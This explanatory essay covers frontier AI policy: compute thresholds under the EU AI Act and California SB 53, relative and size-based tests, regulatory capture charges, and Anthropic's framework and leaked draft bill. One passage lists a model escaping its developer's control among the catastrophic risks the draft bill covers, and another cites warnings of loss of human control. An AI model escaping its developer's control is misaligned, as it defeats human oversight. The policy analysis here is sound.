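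Secrecy must explain some of the gap between forecast and count, but developers also seem to have trained fewer models at this scale than forecasters expected. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models were below 10^26, and Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that GPT-5 had used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had focused on further training a smaller model. So far, missing capable models seems to have been a bigger problem for the US threshold than covering too many. That could change, since Epoch AI also expected training compute to rise again with GPT-6.

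The forecast looks more plausible at 10^25 FLOP. The number of models above that threshold would have to slightly more than double, from 33 in mid-2025 to 77 at the end of 2026, and Epoch AI had identified another 22 models that it thought were below the threshold but could not rule out.

### Raising or lowering the number

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, described a dilemma in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (April 2024). If a government keeps raising the threshold to follow the frontier, it regulates only the largest companies, while smaller ones soon reach the same capabilities with less compute. If it leaves the threshold alone, much of the industry eventually comes under oversight. Ball proposed that governments stop using compute to trigger regulation, except perhaps for reporting.

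Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP. They argued that 10^25 would capture older models that probably posed no systemic risk, and that regulators could thoroughly evaluate only a limited number of models. On Epoch AI's list, 23 of the 25 models with numerical estimates would fall below the new threshold, including both models from the French company Mistral. Luca Bertuzzi of the news service MLex reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Raising the threshold would also have removed the presumption of systemic risk from most of the Claude models released in 2026.

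Lowering the US threshold to 10^25 would bring those models in, but Kumar and Manning forecast that about three times as many models will exceed 10^25 as 10^26 at the end of 2026. One reduction would also not be enough. To follow a fixed capability for four years, a threshold of 10^26 would have to fall to about 1.2 × 10^24 if efficiency improved threefold a year, and to 10^22 if it improved tenfold. Epoch AI had already identified at least 324 models likely to be above 10^23 by May 2025. A law that kept lowering its threshold to match efficiency gains could soon apply to hundreds of models, many of them from the small developers that a frontier-only law is meant to spare.

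### Tying the threshold to the largest run

A relative threshold would rise automatically as training runs grew. Kumar and Manning tested one that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run to date. Their median forecast was 14 to 16 newly covered models a year from 2025 to 2028, a far steadier workload than either fixed threshold would produce. That forecast also falls within the ten to twenty models that Erben and colleagues want regulators to examine.

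The disadvantage for developers is that a rival's training run could determine their legal duties. Rivals may keep their totals secret, and one unusually large run could exempt most other models. Grok 3, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, would have set a relative threshold of 4.6 × 10^25. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released the same month, February 2025, used an estimated 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP and would have been exempt, although it was one of the leading models of its time. Erben and colleagues suggest basing the threshold on the general trend in frontier training runs, which would reduce the effect of a single outlier. A regulator could also publish the threshold once a year so that developers could plan around it.

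### Who can change the number

Article 51 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the Act's threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, including better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission does this through a delegated act, which changes non-essential parts of a law without a new legislative process. Either the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block the change.

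The Commission has been slow to decide whether to use this power. In July 2025 it was preparing to brief member states on an update, which experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for that year. But Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to an update by April 2026. The threshold was still 10^25 in December 2026.

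California's procedure is weaker because its Department of Technology can only recommend changes, and the legislature must pass a new law to adopt them. SB 53 requires the department to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. The bill originally let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers it covered, but legislators removed that power, according to the State Assembly's analysis of SB 53. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required a state agency to update its definition of a covered model every year through regulations.

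When making its recommendations, the department must consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, and align with a federal definition where that is consistent with SB 53's purposes. It must take input from academics, companies, the open-source community and government bodies. It must also consider whether developers can tell before training or deployment that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple to apply, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

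These last three criteria favour a fixed compute figure, because a relative threshold is harder to predict and a capability test produces a result only after training. But the department must also aim for a definition that covers models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", and a threshold of 10^26 FLOP appears to exclude several of them. A lower fixed number would most easily satisfy both requirements, at least for a year or two. The department accepted public input until June 1, 2026, and the state's register of agency reports does not yet list a completed review.

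In August 2026, the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, argued that Congress should have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition based on dangerous capabilities, in consultation with industry, and update it regularly. This would account for efficiency gains, because a model would qualify based on what it could do, however little compute it had used. It would also introduce the delays and disputes of capability testing.

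The think tank wants the category to stay relatively small and to follow the capabilities that create serious risk. A regulator can't do both if hundreds of developers can eventually build models with those capabilities.

### When the frontier moves on

A relative threshold resolves that conflict by keeping the number of covered models small, but it eventually stops covering models as capable as ones it used to cover. Suppose the largest training run grows fivefold a year and training efficiency improves threefold. With a threshold of one-tenth of the largest run at the time, a new developer could match today's largest model and stay below the threshold after about ten months (log 10 / log 15 ≈ 0.85 years). With a threshold fixed at one-tenth of today's largest run, this would take about 2.1 years.

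The original developer would at least have had to assess its model while it was at the frontier, but the newcomer might never have to, and might offer the same capability with fewer safeguards.

Erben and colleagues reply that a capability can become less dangerous as society adapts to it. Defenders can use AI too, and institutions can prepare for attacks they have already seen. The argument is most convincing in cybersecurity, where a company can fix a flaw before attackers have cheap access to a model that can find it. But the time available is short. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capability.

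Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos have found no detectable rise in the share of US adults experiencing cyber incidents since Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. The result is mildly reassuring, but the polls covered only June to September 2026, and a survey of ordinary adults would probably miss a rare attack on a power grid or hospital network. The polls also don't measure the risk from biological weapons. Defences against those, such as new vaccines, can take much longer to develop and distribute than a software fix.

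Adaptation is therefore a reason to relax duties for particular capabilities once defences exist, but a weak reason to exempt every model that falls a certain distance behind the largest training run. The EU could combine a relative threshold with its power to designate models individually. SB 53 doesn't give any California agency that power.

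## Who gains from the line: regulatory capture and smaller developers

Some companies covered by frontier laws also campaigned for them. OpenAI proposed a threshold in 2023, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. Critics call this regulatory capture, in which an industry, or part of it, shapes its own rules for its own benefit. They use the term for three different complaints, and good evidence for one can count against another.

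### What the critics allege

Investors and advocates of open models accuse the leading labs of wanting rules that only they can afford. In June 2023, a month after Altman proposed licensing to the Senate, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen of Andreessen Horowitz wrote that some AI executives stood to profit from regulation that protected them from start-ups and open-source competitors. That October Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google's deep-learning team, said large companies were stoking fear of human extinction to win laws that would damage open-source developers. To support this charge, critics would need to show that small developers could not bear the cost of compliance, and that large labs had lobbied for the rules to cover small developers. A law could also harm start-ups it didn't regulate if it led larger companies to stop releasing the open-weight models those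 start-ups build on.

The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, argues that talk of future catastrophes draws attention away from harm that AI already does in areas such as hiring, policing and welfare. On this view, labs benefit even from a strict frontier law if legislators then don't regulate today's products. Evidence for this would be bills on existing harms that failed because legislators took up a frontier bill instead.

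So far that evidence is mixed. The EU regulates hiring software and frontier models in the same Act. In California, within weeks of signing SB 53, Governor Newsom signed a law on companion chatbots but vetoed a bill to limit automated firing decisions. This sequence doesn't show that SB 53 caused the veto.

Safety advocates say that labs welcome regulation in public and then weaken it in private. One can test this by comparing a bill before and after lobbying and finding out who asked for the changes. In July 2024, Anthropic offered to support SB 1047 if legislators amended it to, among other things, limit the state's power to act against developers before any harm occurred. Legislators made many of the changes, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Critics can say these changes weakened the bill, though Anthropic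 can argue they were needed for more companies to accept it.

A lab that wanted expensive rules to keep out competitors would not normally lobby to make compliance cheaper. So proof that labs had weakened a law would count against the claim that they wanted it as a barrier, unless they had removed only their own duties.

### How SB 53 shrank

The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 lists changes that legislators made "to address opposition concerns". The table shows several of them, with a judgement about which developers gained most.

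| Provision | Earlier version | Later version | Who gained most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue test for a large developer | $100 million | $500 million | Developers between the two figures |
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Not required | Large developers |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million | Large developers |
| Risk assessments of models in internal use | Public | Confidential summaries to the state | Large developers |
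| Whistleblower protection | Included contractors | Employees only | All frontier developers |
| Ban on misleading statements | No exemption for good faith | Exempts reasonable statements made in good faith | All frontier developers |

The higher revenue threshold eased the burden on developers with a fraction of OpenAI's revenue and did nothing for companies of OpenAI's size, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to burden small competitors. Most of the other changes helped the largest companies, which is much more consistent with the charge that the rules were being weakened.

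The list does not show that the frontier labs obtained these changes. The opponents the committee named were all business groups. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright, while the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless it was amended. The committee did not record which group had asked for which change. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also lobbied against the bill, but that does not link the company to any particular amendment.

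Anthropic, by contrast, endorsed the law, praising its exemptions for start-ups and writing that the requirements would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many other frontier companies already followed. Critics can fairly cite the second point, because a law that copies what a company already does adds little work for that company, while a large newcomer has to build the same processes from nothing. But the law also stops established companies from dropping those practices when competition gets tougher, which a voluntary commitment can't do.

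The audit requirement came back in Illinois, where it takes effect two years earlier than the date California's legislators removed.

### OpenAI's request to California

On August 21, 2026, a month after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, the company asked California to strengthen SB 53. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major lab to call for changes to the law. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models in training and evaluation, and to set stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

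Darren Kimura, a technology executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that large companies might absorb the costs of such rules more easily than their competitors. OpenAI's experience suggests that the costs are real, since the company said its tighter security had taken "substantial engineering work", used a meaningful amount of compute and delayed its research. Some of that work costs about the same whether a company trains one model or ten, so it takes a larger share of a small company's budget.

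Whether the request would create a barrier depends on which developers California applied the new duties to. Duties that applied only above $500 million in revenue, like the safety-framework duty, would burden OpenAI's large rivals and spare almost every start-up. But if the duties covered every developer above 10^26 FLOP, a start-up training its first frontier model would have to pay for continuous monitoring before it had anything to sell.

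OpenAI had begun asking for frontier legislation before the break-in. On June 2 it published a blueprint for a federal law that would adopt recent and pending state rules, an approach it called "reverse federalism" (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). OpenAI has a commercial reason to want a single national law, which would spare it and smaller frontier developers from following several state laws.

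### Anthropic's framework and the leaked bill

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) proposed covering developers of models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train, if those developers also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator. A government agency would review the coverage criteria every year.

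Compared with SB 53, this would cover more models but fewer small companies. A developer below both size limits would have no duties, even if it trained a model with 10^27 FLOP, whereas SB 53 would still impose its basic duties on that developer.

The proposal did not satisfy David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to President Trump. In August he accused Amodei of using fear of AI to get rules that only Anthropic could easily follow, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). He preferred to discipline developers through product liability rather than government approval, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Liability needs no compute threshold and applies to companies of every size. But it mostly works after someone has been harmed, and a small developer could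 not pay for a billion-dollar disaster.

On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could have a model blocked only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 defines as catastrophic. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that labs could pay their own evaluators if the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it to Commerce.

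Sacks attacked the draft the next day for covering too many companies, while safety advocates thought its requirements were too weak. Shakeel Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the bill already before Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits.

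Commerce would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to weigh the harm an order might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not also require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

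According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the draft would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety and civil rights. That exception matters for the AI Now Institute's complaint because the draft would not have traded away state protections in those two areas.

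Anthropic wrote both the June framework and the draft, so comparing them shows what the company changed. The framework had already listed the route through the courts as one option for preventing abuse of the government's power. The draft was weaker on evaluators than the framework, in which Anthropic had proposed standards for evaluators and a possible licensing system, and had warned that companies might shop for the most generous evaluator. Anthropic had also said in June that Congress should override state law only with a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. The draft would have overridden state law without meeting that condition. These changes are better evidence for the charge of weakening than anything in the SB 53 record, because there is no doubt that Anthropic made them.

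Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft was "a translation" of the framework into legislative language and did not include everything the company wanted. He said some ideas, including those in Amodei's recent essay on pacing AI development, were too new to turn into law. He also said the damage thresholds came from California's law and might need revision, and he promised to narrow the language on state law. He argued that the power to block models was large enough to need a meaningful legal standard to prevent abuse, but that the standard should not be so high that the government could never use the power.

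The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) rejected that balance in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He argued that some mistakes with frontier AI would be irreversible, so the government should be able to halt a model first and defend the decision in court afterwards. He added that the evaluator the lab chose might be the government's only source of information from inside the lab. A week later, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) described the draft as stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, but not clearly better than passing nothing. Hashim had also credited the draft with good provisions on company security and on AI systems that automate AI research.

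In late November, Amodei publicly called for federal legislation, citing the risks of biological attacks, widespread job losses and loss of human control. Sacks responded on November 30 by again raising the effect on small companies.

### Would the threshold reach start-ups?

Sacks originally charged that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). In November he added that 10^25 FLOP was about 100 times less compute than the leading models used, and that established companies could absorb the costs more easily, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

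He is right about the compute threshold taken alone. Suppose a training chip averages 4 × 10^14 operations per second and rents for $2 an hour. A run of 10^25 FLOP then takes about 6.9 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million:

10^25 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^10 seconds ≈ 6.9 million hours

Many start-ups could pay for that, and the price will probably fall.

But the framework that Cimino said the draft translated also has a size test. A start-up that spent $14 million on its largest run would be far below the $1 billion limit on research spending, and would have no duties until it crossed that limit or earned $500 million a year from AI. If the bill keeps both conditions, it will not reach most of Silicon Valley. Sacks's charge would be true only if Congress dropped the size test or set it much lower.

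A few start-ups might still qualify. Cesar Fernandez, who handles Anthropic's relations with state and local governments, told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine a startup" reaching $500 million in revenue. The magazine countered that a handful of promising ones arguably could, since competitive models now require billions of dollars in capital. Such companies are new but not especially small, and one that spends $1 billion a year on research can afford an evaluator.

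Fine-tuning could bring a larger group of companies under the law. Suppose a software company earns $600 million a year from AI products and adapts an open-weight model that another company trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The software company would have to comply if the law counts the original training, but would almost certainly fall far below the threshold if only its own training counts. Anthropic's framework leaves this question open, and Congress could resolve it by counting only each developer's own compute.

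Sacks's comparison with the frontier also needs correcting, because McCandlish's disclosure means that most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some at the frontier, exceeded the proposed threshold by less than a factor of ten, if at all. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish said the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most other developers because Anthropic believed it trained its models more efficiently, though he admitted he could not see competitors' figures.

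If McCandlish is right, Anthropic is asking for a rule that would extend coverage to more of its own models than its rivals' models. That weakens the charge of self-interest but does not refute it, because Anthropic already publishes detailed reports on its models, so covering more of them would add less work for Anthropic than for a large rival with fewer safety staff.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

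Dean Ball, who had argued against compute thresholds in 2024, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan developed the idea of a size test further in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. They proposed that frontier rules should apply based on a company's characteristics, such as its annual spending on AI research or compute, rather than the properties of a particular model. Rules on models and their uses would remain but matter less. The duties would often concern the company's procedures and activities.

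This approach suits risks that are not tied to any one released model. A company needs to protect its model weights from theft and supervise the AI systems its staff use, however much compute went into each system. A spending test also works better as algorithms improve, because a company's research budget usually stays large even when its models fall below a FLOP threshold.

A company that spent $2 billion a year on AI and had trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, but had sold nothing, would face only the basic duties under SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, because their upper tiers require revenue. Anthropic's framework would impose all of its duties on that company, because spending alone satisfies its size test. A test that either revenue or spending can satisfy is therefore better at covering a well-funded developer before it has customers.

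Legislators also disagree about whether small companies should have any duties. The discussion draft that became the FRONTIER Act set a revenue minimum even for its lowest tier, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The bill introduced in July has no such minimum. A small company with a powerful model would therefore have to file some paperwork, but the government would know that the model exists.

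The California Report on Frontier AI Policy objected to thresholds based on a developer's size because small companies can build risky models, and it gave DeepSeek as an example. The Chinese company published enough about its V3 model, released in December 2024, to estimate its training compute. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

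That is a third of the threshold that Anthropic proposes, so a model like V3 would fall outside its framework even without a size test. Adding a size test would give such a model a second exemption. A size test addresses the complaint that frontier rules are too expensive for small developers, but it cannot identify a small developer whose model is dangerous.

Anthropic suggests adding a capability threshold as the compute needed for dangerous models falls. To cover a future company like DeepSeek, that threshold would have to apply to developers of any size, so a small company might have to pay for evaluations that the size test would have spared it. The framework also proposes public funding for evaluators and, ideally, a government agency that can do the testing itself. Either would let a regulator examine a small company's model without charging the company.
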